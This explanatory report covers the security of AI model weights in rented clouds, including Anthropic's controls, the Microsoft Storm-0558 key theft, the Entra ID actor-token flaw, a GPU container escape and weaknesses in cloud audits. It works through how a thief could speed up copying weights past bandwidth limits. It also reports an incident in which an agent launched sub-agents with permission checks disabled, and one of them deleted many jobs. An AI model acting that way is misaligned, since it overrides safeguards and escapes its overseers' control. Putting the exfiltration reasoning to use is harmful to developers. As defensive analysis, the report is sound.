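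Hardware security keys protect against fake login pages. Each key ties its response to the web domain that requested it, so a response given to a fake page doesn't work on the real one. Anthropic's login system also accepts only approved, company-managed laptops. If a thief steals a valid token, a rule on the cloud resources rejects any sensitive operation from outside approved network locations, so the thief has to work from inside Anthropic's network, where he is easier to notice.

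An attacker who cannot reach the weights might alter the programs that handle them. For code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires cryptographically signed changes and extra reviews for some of them, and it names a team responsible for critical parts. Its build system also checks signatures. These rules apply before the software reaches a rented machine and protect against a compromised supplier or a single employee who tries to add a back door. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, which saves time but adds another component it has to trust.

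In the cloud itself, a storage policy also blocks anyone from writing weights to locations outside Anthropic's security perimeter, which stops an intruder or careless employee from copying them to another storage account. Network segmentation separates systems by sensitivity, so someone who breaks into a less sensitive one cannot move freely to the machines that hold weights.

### How long it takes to copy the weights

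Limits on outbound bandwidth are for the case where the other controls have failed. The intruder is inside the cluster and can read the weights, but he still has to get a very large file out. The time this takes is

t = 8W/b

where W is the size of the weights in bytes, b is the speed of the connection in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1 Gbit/s the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 Mbit/s it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. All the figures in this example are illustrative, because Anthropic has not published its limits.

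A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights or by splitting them among several connections. If compression leaves a fraction c of the original size, and the thief uses n connections, each with its own limit, the transfer time becomes t = 8cW/(nb).

| One terabyte of weights | At 1 Gbit/s per connection | At 10 Mbit/s per connection |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file, one connection | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
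| Compressed to 70% without loss | 1.6 hours | 6.5 days |
| Rounded from 16 bits per weight to 4 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| Whole file, split among 20 connections | 7 minutes | 11 hours |
| Rounded to 4 bits and split among 20 | 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

Rounding the weights makes the stolen model somewhat worse. Splitting them across machines doesn't reduce its quality, but it helps the thief only if each machine has its own bandwidth limit. A cluster of 1,000 machines limited to 10 Mbit/s each can send 10 Gbit/s in total, enough to move a terabyte in about 13 minutes, so the limit has to apply to the cluster as a whole.

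The bandwidth limit also has to be low enough that someone notices the transfer before it ends. If the security team needs a day to detect it and cut the connection, the total limit for one terabyte must stay below about 93 Mbit/s, or 23 Mbit/s if the thief has rounded the weights to 4 bits. A patient thief might use only a tenth of a 10 Mbit/s limit and hide the transfer in normal traffic for three months. To detect this, the monitoring software would have to add up the cluster's outgoing traffic over weeks.

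A case from April 2026 suggests that a day may be optimistic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained an API key, a credential for sending queries to Anthropic's models, that gave access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors never reached any model weights, which Anthropic presumably watches more closely than ordinary queries. Still, a thief with two weeks could finish the 9.3-day transfer.

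Strict limits suit a server that only runs a model, because its answers to customers are mostly text and take up a few kilobytes each. But a developer that uses several clouds also has to move the weights between them, and it will want to do this quickly. An intruder can try to use any exception the developer makes for these transfers.

In May 2025 Anthropic called its bandwidth controls preliminary and experimental, but said they had already been useful because setting them up forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems. By August 2026 Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so a transfer to an unapproved destination should fail regardless of its speed.

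### Evidence that the controls work

The May 2025 report does not measure whether the controls reduce break-ins. Anthropic described audits, penetration tests and exercises simulating an attack, but the only result it gave was that auditors had made "important suggestions" about the initial design. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do, so some controls had gaps when ASL-3 took effect.

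NIST's architecture is a design and includes no test of its effect either. The effect would be difficult to measure because a company that adopts zero trust has usually improved its security in other ways at the same time, so comparing it with companies that have not adopted zero trust would overstate the effect. A better test would introduce the controls in one part of a company before another and have the same team attack both parts. Even this would only show how well the controls stop the testers, who may be less capable or less patient than a real thief.

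Incidents are weaker evidence, but they can show what a control did not cover. The August 2026 risk report describes one on a cluster with very sensitive resources. An Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company did not log, gave an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) an open-ended job there. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone, but someone copying model weights would not leave such an obvious trace. The company believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

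The same risk report lists ten controls on weights, and Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six. Withholding known weaknesses from attackers is reasonable, but it means outside readers cannot tell whether a particular control, such as the bandwidth limit, works as described.

### The same controls against a provider insider

Anthropic designed most of these controls to stop attackers who enter through its own accounts, laptops and networks. An insider at the cloud provider can instead start from the host machine that Anthropic's systems run on. The table assumes a typical cloud arrangement because Anthropic does not publish exactly where it enforces each control.

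| Control | Attacker it stops | Where it runs | Against a provider insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by two people | Outsider with one stolen account; one dishonest employee | Tenant's access system and the key policy | Fails if he can read host memory or controls the key service |
| Hardware keys and approved devices | Outsider with a stolen password | Tenant's laptops and login system | Still works, but he doesn't need to log in as the tenant's staff |
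| Approved software only | Outsider with malware | Tenant's laptops | Still works, but he doesn't need a laptop |
| Signed and reviewed code | Compromised supplier; one dishonest employee | Tenant's repositories and build system | Fails if he can alter the program once it is on the host |
| Storage policy, hourly logins and network location rules | Outsider with a stolen token | Provider's identity and storage services | Fails if he controls those services |
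| Segmentation and outbound limits | Intruder already inside the cluster | Provider's network or host software | Fails if he controls the network or can carry a drive out |
| Central logging | Anyone whose requests look unusual | Tenant's monitoring, partly fed by the provider's logs | Misses copying that happens beneath the virtual machine |

An insider who controls the hypervisor has the most direct route to the weights, because they can read host memory without making a request. The tenant's logs may show nothing unusual, since the server loaded the weights for a legitimate reason.

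Someone who controls the network can get around the bandwidth limits by raising them or by sending the data over a management network that the tenant cannot see. A technician who can remove hardware doesn't need the network, but any disk he takes holds only encrypted data.

The identity service is a less obvious weak point because the tenant writes the rules. The tenant decides that a session lasts an hour or that a request must come from a certain network, but the provider's software checks these conditions. NIST warns that anyone who can change a policy engine's rules can approve access that the organisation never intended. In a rented cloud, this includes some of the provider's administrators. The storage service will also treat an intruder who can forge the provider's credentials as a legitimate user.

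The controls can still hinder an insider with limited rights. A network engineer at the provider may be able to lift the bandwidth limit but not read host memory, while a hypervisor administrator may be unable to change the network. Each would then need the other's help or have to attack the tenant's systems as an outsider would. This protection depends on how strictly the provider separates its employees' duties, which the tenant does not decide. If the tenant sends its logs to a system outside the provider's control, an insider cannot alter old entries but can stop new ones from arriving.

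Anthropic tries to cover the rest by placing requirements on its hosts. It stated that partners must have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, protections against insiders, audit logs, penetration tests and an approval process for access to model deployments. The providers run these controls themselves, so Anthropic has to rely on contracts and audits to know that they work. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it expected weights to become harder to protect as it adds new computers from providers whose security varies in quality.

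Confidential computing is meant to provide the missing protection against the hypervisor, but NVIDIA makes the tenant responsible for flaws in the application and in the network between applications. A tenant using it would therefore still need most of Anthropic's controls.

According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its security and safety plans, in February 2026 the company was considering a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout model development. In April it chose its first two moonshot projects, which did not include this study. One was a small prototype of Anthropic's main systems under extreme security, including networks cut off from the outside. In May, Anthropic doubted that such networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built the prototype and planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future".

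In the same October update, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security. It said it did so because it was building more of its own data centres and making more use of bare-metal machines, which run without a provider's hypervisor. Renting a bare-metal machine removes one of the layers an insider could use, but the provider's technicians can still open the case. The isolated prototype did not address that risk either. Anthropic said it had concentrated on how much isolation would reduce productivity and had not focused on corresponding physical security.

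## Microsoft's stolen signing key and other failures of a provider's access system

Many of Anthropic's controls work only if the cloud provider correctly identifies whoever makes a request. In May 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, began reading the email of Microsoft's customers, including senior US officials, using login credentials they had forged. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel of US officials and private security experts. The hackers took emails, not model weights, but an AI developer that rents computers relies on the same kind of identity system.

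### What a signing key does

When an employee logs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity system checks who she is and issues a token, a short file containing her identity and what she may use. The system signs the token with a private key. Other services, such as email or storage, check the signature with the matching public key and accept the token's contents if the signature is valid. They usually don't check whether the identity system issued the token. Anyone who holds the private key can therefore write a token for any user the key covers, without that user's password, security key or laptop.

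Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. Microsoft planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the procedure caused a major outage. It also had no automatic alert for old keys, so the 2016 key could still sign valid tokens in 2023.

The consumer key should not have worked on business and government accounts, which have separate signing keys. But customers had asked for a single list of both kinds of key, and Microsoft provided one without adequately updating the software that had to tell them apart. As a result, Exchange Online, its email service for organisations, accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. With the key and this flaw, the hackers could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox.

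The hackers chose their targets carefully. The Cyber Safety Review Board counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims, with at least 391 of the accounts in the United States. The hackers broke into the email of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They could also have used the key on other applications that accepted tokens signed with it, but Microsoft was confident from its logs that they had not.

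### How the State Department noticed

Microsoft learned of the intrusion from a customer, the State Department. On 15 June 2023 the department's security team noticed unusual access to its mail, and the next day an alert the team had written went off several times. The alert used a log of access to messages in each mailbox to detect applications that did not normally open them. It had produced false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft.

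Only customers with a premium licence could see this log, and few if any of the other victims had bought one. The log was also not enough by itself, since few organisations studied it in detail, whereas State's analysts had three years of experience with unusual mailbox access.

The Commerce Department had neither the licence nor the alert. On 23 June Microsoft told the department that it was a victim and switched on the extra logging, but could not supply full logs for earlier weeks because Microsoft had never collected them. Microsoft at first dated the theft to 21 June, but records later showed that the hackers had got in by 6 June.

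Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or infected someone's device. It did not discover until 26 June that they were signing their own tokens. After Microsoft revoked the key, the hackers tried to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing, which suggested that the fix had worked.

### What Microsoft could not establish

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key, ranging from an insider who stole it when it was created to a quantum computer that broke the encryption. By the time the Board finished its review, nine months after the discovery, Microsoft had confirmed none of them.

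In September 2023 Microsoft had published an apparent explanation. It wrote that the key had most probably ended up in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails, and that staff had moved the dump to a less protected network. Storm-0558 could have reached that network through an engineer's account it had taken over in 2021. The engineer worked for a company Microsoft had bought, and Microsoft had given him access to its corporate network without noticing that his device was already compromised.

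Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November 2023 but did not correct the public statement until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. It also had no direct evidence connecting the 2021 intrusion to the stolen key.

The Board considered the theft far more serious because Microsoft could not explain it, and so could not know whether it had closed the route the hackers used or whether they had taken other keys. Microsoft's investigation found no sign of a malicious insider, but a tenant cannot rely much on that finding because Microsoft had no logs showing how or when the key was stolen.

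### The Board's judgement and Microsoft's response

The US Department of Homeland Security released the review on 2 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and "should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

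The strongest support for this verdict is that other providers already had defences Microsoft lacked. Google recorded as many of its credentials as possible in a database when it issued them, so it could recognise a forgery. Amazon gave each customer separate keys and had them sign individual requests, which left no general-purpose token to steal. At least one large provider was already using each of the technical measures the Board recommended. But the Board relied on what these companies told it in meetings, so their systems may have had weaknesses it did not hear about.

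Microsoft announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. According to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*, by September 2024 Microsoft had automated the replacement of its signing keys and moved them into hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign on request and are designed never to release the key. Microsoft (2025) reported in April that it had also put the consumer signing service into confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware encrypts.

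Charlie Bell, then in charge of security at Microsoft, said these changes help against the methods "that we suspect the actor used", according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025). The changes make a key harder to copy. An intruder who takes over the signing service can still use the module to sign tokens, but only while he has access.

By November 2025, Microsoft had moved about 95% of the machines that sign tokens for Entra ID, its identity system for organisations, into confidential computing. It was also using standard software to check more than 94% of Entra ID tokens inside the company, which should make a mix-up between consumer and business keys less likely. It reported progress on two of the Board's other recommendations, checking tokens against a record and limiting what each key can sign, but gave no percentages.

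In Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the programme's objectives had reached their target, three were close and twelve had made significant progress. If the list still has the 29 objectives it had in November, the other eleven are further behind. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) put "cross-boundary credential isolation", which should stop an intruder from using credentials from one environment in another, at 98.7%.

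Microsoft measured all of this itself. High percentages also give limited reassurance, because an attacker can look for whatever is still unprotected, and Storm-0558 needed only one forgotten key. Rob Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its basic security. His opinion carries some weight because he had served on the Board that criticised the company.

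### The actor-token flaw in Entra ID

In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way to pose as any user in almost any organisation that used Entra ID, without a stolen signing key. Microsoft's services used "actor tokens" to act for users when communicating with each other. Mollema explains in *One Token to rule them all* that an older interface for managing Entra ID did not properly check which tenant (one customer's separate set of users and rules) such a token came from. A token from his own test tenant therefore worked in other customers' tenants.

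Entra ID customers can write access policies that, for example, admit only approved laptops. Microsoft did not apply these policies to actor tokens, so even a careful customer had no setting that would have protected it. The tokens were valid for 24 hours, and nobody could revoke them during that time.

An attacker posing as a customer's highest-ranking administrator could have created accounts and given himself rights over everything the customer kept in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. If a developer stored model weights there, the attacker could probably have changed the rules protecting them.

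The attacker could have read a tenant's list of users and its security policies without leaving any record. Changes usually left a record, but it listed a real administrator as the person responsible, alongside the name of a Microsoft service. This combination was unusual, so Mollema and other researchers used it to write a search that customers could run on their own logs. A security team that did not know about the combination would probably have taken the change for an administrator's normal work.

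Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. In August it also restricted who could obtain the tokens. Microsoft told him that its internal records showed no abuse. Customers can look for suspicious changes themselves, but they have to take Microsoft's word that nobody read their data, because reading left no trace in their tenants.

On 4 September Microsoft published a notice saying customers did not need to do anything. SecurityWeek objected that this disguised a much greater threat. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Publishing a notice was an improvement, since cloud companies often don't disclose flaws they can fix themselves, a practice the Board had asked them to end. But customers did not learn how serious the flaw had been until Mollema published his account on 17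 September, two months after the fix.

Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, pointed out that the flaw had gone undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative. The programme was about 20 months old when Mollema found the flaw. Microsoft's progress figures cover known problems, so customers could not have learned about this one from them.

Mollema thought that the separate clouds Microsoft runs for some governments were probably safe from an attack launched in the public cloud because they use their own signing keys, but he could not test this. His reasoning supports the Board's advice to limit what each signing key covers.

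### Why the tenant's own rules did not help

A customer renting cloud computers might write a zero-trust rule that lets only the release team read the model's weights, and only from company laptops. But the provider's identity system usually verifies who is making each request. Storm-0558 forged the proof of identity, and Microsoft's software did not apply customers' rules to requests made with actor tokens, so a stricter rule would not have helped in either case.

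Checks on a person's device and location mostly happen at login, before the identity system issues a token. An attacker who forges a token never logs in, so he avoids those checks. He can also avoid a rule that requires a second employee's approval, unless the system that holds the weights checks for the approval itself. If he can pose as the server that loads the weights at night, he may not need approval at all. The Board did not establish whether the 2016 key could have signed a token for such a server, so this is an example of what an attacker might do with a stolen signing key, not a finding about that intrusion.

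Habryka and Karnofsky argued about whether a provider's own staff count as attackers. Storm-0558, an outside group, obtained a signing key that gave it one of Microsoft's most important powers, apparently without an insider's help. The commercial incentives that discourage Microsoft's executives from robbing a customer do not affect a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, so it probably would not have covered a similar attack on Claude's weights.

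### Escaping from a shared GPU server

An attacker who controls the machine that holds the weights doesn't need to forge a token. Some AI hosting services run several customers' programs on one GPU server in containers, which keep the programs apart but, unlike virtual machines, share one operating system. Many of these services use the NVIDIA Container Toolkit to give the programs access to the GPUs.

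In 2025 the cloud security company Wiz found that a malicious container could use a flaw in this toolkit to take full control of the server. Wiz warns in *NVIDIAScape* that one customer could then steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on the same hardware. Wiz sells security products, so it has an interest in describing such risks as serious, but NVIDIA's own notice, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), also lists data tampering and disclosure as possible consequences.

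Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published its security notice on 15 July. Wiz released the technical details two days later, which increased the risk to any provider that had not yet updated its servers. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that listed no known exploitation, but CISA made it on 18 July, one day after the details came out, which was too early to tell much.

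Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit the year before, and had also used container escapes to reach customer data at the hosting companies Replicate and DigitalOcean. It advises providers that separate customers with containers to add at least one stronger barrier, such as virtual machines.

The danger is greatest for a small developer that puts its model on a shared service. A company that rents a whole data centre has no other customers on its servers, but it may still run containers that include other people's software. Wiz notes that an attacker could tamper with a container before it reaches the server. The attacker would then control a machine that may hold weights in memory, and could probably use the machine's credentials to request more from storage.

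### What a tenant can do

Four remedies reduce a tenant's dependence on the provider's identity system. The table compares how well each protects against an outsider with a stolen password, someone who can forge the provider's tokens, and someone who controls the server.

| Remedy | Stolen password | Forged provider token | Control of the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key held by the tenant | Helps if releasing the key requires a separate check | Works if the key service doesn't accept the provider's tokens | Fails once the server has decrypted the weights |
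| Separate identity provider | Depends on how strict its login is | Works only for systems that don't accept the provider's tokens | Fails |
| Hardware-bound credentials | Works well | Fails | Fails |
| Independent logs | May reveal the theft | May reveal it if the provider logs the access | Will probably miss it |

A tenant that holds its own encryption key gets the most protection, but how much depends on where the key is kept. If it is in the provider's key service, a forged token may be enough to have the weights decrypted. The tenant can instead keep the key in its own hardware and release it only to a server that passes attestation. Someone with a forged token would then get only an encrypted file.

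This would not necessarily have protected the State Department's emails. An email service has to decrypt messages to display them, so it would have requested the key for anyone who appeared to be a legitimate user. Model weights are easier to protect this way because only the tenant's own program has to read them, not the provider's storage service. But if the tenant's key service fails, no new server can load the model.

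A tenant can also hold the key that signs its requests. Oracle's cloud requires each customer to have its own key pair for this purpose, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. If the private key stays with the tenant, an attacker cannot steal it from the provider. However, an attacker who can change the provider's records might still be able to register their own key in the tenant's name.

With a separate identity provider, employees log in through another company's system. The cloud provider then usually exchanges that login for a token of its own, which a thief with the cloud provider's signing key can still forge. A separate identity provider is most useful for a developer that rents from several clouds. If the developer used Microsoft's identity system to log in to Amazon and Google as well, a failure at Microsoft could expose its weights on all three.

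The identity company is also an attractive target. Security researchers have linked Storm-0558 to a 2011 break-in at RSA. Tens of millions of people used RSA's login devices, and the thieves took the secrets that generated the devices' codes.

Hardware-bound credentials protect against phishing and stolen passwords, which are probably much more common than stolen signing keys. Microsoft is pushing its customers towards passkeys, which log a user in with a private key instead of a password. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra ID authentication overhaul to start in September 2026* (2026) reports that from February 2027, users who rely on text messages or phone calls as a second login step will have to register a passkey before they can sign in. Some passkeys sync between a user's devices, but Microsoft recommends that administrators use passkeys that stay on one piece of hardware, according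 to Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits SMS and voice MFA can’t stop AI attacks, mandates passkeys* (2026).

A provider can also tie each token to a particular session, so that a thief who copies one cannot use it elsewhere. This might have stopped Storm-0558 from using the engineer's stolen token to enter Microsoft's network in 2021. It would not stop someone with the signing key, who could make a new token for their own session.

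Independent logs are useful because a forged token has no matching login. If the provider's log shows that an employee opened a file, but the tenant's own login system has no record of her logging in, someone may have forged her token. This comparison requires logs that connect each token to the login behind it, which Microsoft's customers did not have in 2023. The Board wanted providers to log all access to customers' business data, including access by the providers themselves, keep the records for at least six months and make them available free of charge.

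Unusual access should be easier to spot for weights than for email, because only a few programs need to read them. But the tenant cannot save a record that the provider never made, and there would have been no record of the data an attacker read using actor tokens. The tenant may also notice an intrusion in the logs too late to stop the theft. The State Department later told the FBI that the hackers had been in its mailboxes since 13 June, two days before the department noticed them. Two days is long enough to copy a model's weights if outbound traffic is not tightly limited.

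## What provider audits cover, and the Microsoft digital escort case

Anthropic requires its vendors to undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. A tenant can rarely send its own people into a provider's data centre, so it relies on what an auditor saw there. The provider usually chooses and pays the auditor, and writes the system description that the auditor tests.

### Four ways of checking a provider

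In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a provider's controls over the data it handles. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria in five categories, of which only security is required. The provider's management describes the system, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is fair. For a Type I report, the auditor judges the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months.

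ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. The auditor checks that the company identifies its risks, chooses controls to address them and reviews the results. The standard lists 93 controls, and the company may omit any of them if it can justify doing so. The certificate gives a tenant little more than the company's name, its sites and a sentence on scope.

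The US government set up FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to vet the same cloud service. The government writes the requirements, and an assessor hired by the provider tests the service against them every year. Since June 2026 FedRAMP has called its approval a "certification" to distinguish it from each agency's own approval, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains. Providers generally have to publish only basic facts, such as who their assessor is and when the next report is due, according to FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026). An AI developer is not a federal agency, so it may have to ask the provider for the rest.

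A tenant can also negotiate the right to inspect the provider, either directly or through an auditor it chooses. Large cloud providers generally prefer to share existing reports, because they cannot let thousands of customers inspect their buildings. A tenant that rents a whole data centre has more bargaining power. European Union law requires banks to obtain inspection rights from technology suppliers that support their critical functions, so providers do grant these rights when they have to.

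| | SOC 2 Type II | ISO 27001 | FedRAMP | Audit right in the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | Provider, within the accountants' criteria | Provider | Government sets the requirements; provider defines the service | Tenant and provider, by negotiation |
| Who pays | Provider | Provider | Provider | Usually the tenant |
| What the auditor examines | Samples of records, settings and staff actions | The management process, with samples of controls and sites | Settings, code and live processes, with samples where useful | Whatever the contract allows |
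| Period | Usually the past 6 to 12 months | Three-year certificate with yearly checks | Yearly assessment | The visit, plus any records the provider must show |
| What the tenant may read | The full report, under a confidentiality agreement | The certificate and sometimes the list of controls | Agencies read the full package; others see basic facts | Its own auditor's findings |

Some companies also pay an outside security firm to review a single technical claim. Amazon hired NCC Group to do this, and WhatsApp hired Trail of Bits.

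### A technician and a GPU server

A tenant who has the provider's SOC 2 report may want to know whether anything in the report makes a technician at the provider less likely to open a GPU server and copy the model weights from its memory.

Audit reports typically state that the provider encrypts all stored customer data. Even if the auditor found no exceptions, this encryption doesn't protect the weights in memory from the technician, because they are already decrypted there.

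Another is that managers approve each person's access to the server halls and review the list of badge holders every quarter. This helps keep out strangers and former employees, but not the technician, who is on the list because he repairs the servers.

A statement directly relevant to the theft would be that the provider clears the memory before anyone opens a customer's server, that two people attend, and that a camera records the work. The tenant should then read how the auditor tested it, because comparing 25 repairs with the recordings is much better evidence than reading the provider's repair policy. A report without such a statement can still be free of exceptions, because the auditor tests only the controls that management lists. The provider may also rent the building from another company and leave the landlord's doors and cameras out of the report.

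Even a well-tested control leaves room for a rare failure. If a control fails in a fraction p of cases and the auditor samples n of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a sample of 25, an auditor has a 93% chance of noticing a control that fails one time in ten, but only a 22% chance if it fails one time in a hundred. If the provider carried out 2,000 repairs in a year and one of them was a theft, the sample has a 1.25% chance of including it. Even then, the auditor might not recognise the theft, because a careful thief would have filled in the repair ticket correctly.

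### Engineers in China and the escorts who typed for them

Sampling also fails to reveal a daily practice if nobody asks about it. In July 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. These systems held some of the department's most sensitive data below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations. The department's rules required anyone handling such data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident.

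Microsoft solved this by putting an American between the engineer and the system. The engineer filed a ticket for a job such as updating a firewall. A "digital escort" with a US security clearance picked up the ticket and met the engineer on a video call. The engineer sent the commands, and the escort pasted them into the government's cloud. A former Microsoft manager who negotiated with the government told ProPublica that defence officials had raised the idea of hiring US citizens to do the work directly. Microsoft considered this too expensive.

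The escorts could watch for engineers trying to view passwords or customer data, and could end the session and report it, but they often could not judge the commands. One staffing company advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour. The main requirement was a security clearance, and technical skills were only preferred. The company's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with the engineers in China. Matthew Erickson, who had worked on the system at Microsoft, said escorts "would have no idea" if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. A similar escort on a rented AI cluster would be just as unlikely to notice that a repair script also copied the model's weights.

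Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that it trained the escorts, and that a US employee reviewed requests through an internal process called Lockbox. It also had audit logs and automated code reviews, which could plausibly have caught a clumsy attack. An escort told ProPublica that a malicious update would "absolutely" get caught, but had no idea whether it would be caught before it did damage. Erickson thought the systems an engineer could disrupt were limited in scope, and saw the escort as "a recording and a witness".

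There is no public evidence that any of the engineers abused the arrangement. The Pentagon opened an investigation but told ProPublica it could not comment on whether it had found anything.

### What Microsoft disclosed and who reviewed it

Microsoft said that it had disclosed the escorts and that the government had approved them. ProPublica obtained the security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department in February 2025. Microsoft explained two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan that a screened operator escorts any unscreened person who needs access. It did not mention China, nor did it disclose that the unscreened people included foreigners working abroad or that the escorts could be a staffing company's contractors.

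An assessor could have checked a real escorted session against this description and found that it matched. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the process to Kratos, the assessor it hired, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not answer when ProPublica asked whether its assessors knew that unscreened staff could include foreigners.

The Defense Information Systems Agency, the department's IT agency, reviewed the plan and accepted it. When ProPublica asked about escorts, an agency spokesman contacted more than three dozen colleagues and found none who knew of the escorts. John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, blamed a failure to ask Microsoft "the perfect question". That explanation is generous to Microsoft, which knew about the citizenship rule and created the escort system to get around it.

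Others had a chance to notice the escort arrangement. In 2024 Tom Schiller, who had briefly worked for the staffing company, complained to a Defense Department hotline. The IT agency's inspector general interviewed him and three others, then closed the case and referred it to management. The Cyber Safety Review Board did not mention escorts in its report on the 2023 email theft, and two of its members did not recall discussing them.

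NIST's guidance already recommended that anyone escorting uncleared maintenance staff be technically qualified, but assessors may not check this often. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) lists the controls that assessors must test every year under Rev5, the older of FedRAMP's two routes to certification. The list includes physical access to buildings but not the control on maintenance staff, which assessors need to test only once every three years. FedRAMP recommends testing every control each year but does not require it.

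### What the government changed

Three days after ProPublica's first article, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems. In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the investigation, a new outside audit and a letter of concern to Microsoft. Such a letter is milder than the notice that can lead to the end of a contract. According to ProPublica, Hegseth said the programme had been "designed to comply with contracting rules" but had exposed the department to unacceptable risk.

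In September the department issued new rules that, according to ProPublica, barred staff from adversarial countries and required escorts to be technically qualified in the system they give access to. Providers must also log the identities of the escort and the engineer, the country of origin, the commands run and the settings changed. An assessor can now pick a command from the log and ask the escort to explain it, although the provider still keeps the log.

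The ban became law as part of the annual defence act, signed on 18 December 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025). Summaries differ on whom it covers. Nextgov/FCW's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located in certain countries, while GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes a ban on citizens of those countries. The difference matters for a Chinese citizen working in Seattle or an American working in Beijing. ProPublica reported that the law also requires the defence secretary to brief Congress on the changes, including any security incidents, by June 2026 and then yearly for three years.

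### The five-year review of GCC High

Microsoft also used engineers in China to service GCC High, a version of Office 365 for sensitive government data. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that in this case the government's reviewers did ask difficult questions, but approved the product without getting the answers. The report drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

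The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after an outside assessor examined it, and FedRAMP began its review that April. The reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moves between servers and where it is encrypted and decrypted. Members of the team said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such details. Microsoft called the request too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service, but they never got the detail they wanted for that either.

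A former reviewer said that both of Microsoft's assessors, Coalfire and then Kratos, had privately told FedRAMP that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed. Kratos stands by its official assessment and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine. Coalfire did not respond to ProPublica's questions.

After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the process in October 2023 and told Microsoft to start again. In December, FedRAMP's director met Microsoft and the Justice Department, which sided with Microsoft. John Bergin, Microsoft's representative, argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the Justice Department and of an assessor that FedRAMP had accredited. That argument depended on the assessors having seen everything, and according to the former reviewer, they had told FedRAMP that they had not.

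A new director restarted the review in 2024. His team got through two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how quickly it fixed them. The team reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". But several agencies already depended on GCC High, because the rules let them use it during the review. On 26 December 2024 FedRAMP authorised it, subject to continued oversight, and warned agencies of unknown risks in a cover report.

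Bergin told ProPublica that Microsoft's drawings were always missing something because FedRAMP had no standard for them. Microsoft said it had provided comprehensive documentation and had never received the team's final criticism. It has since said that it met the conditions. It also points out that each agency makes the final decision to accept the risk. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, similarly describes the programme's job as giving agencies enough information to decide. But many agencies lack the staff to study a package that can run to thousands of pages, so they rely on FedRAMP's approval.

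### FedRAMP's reforms

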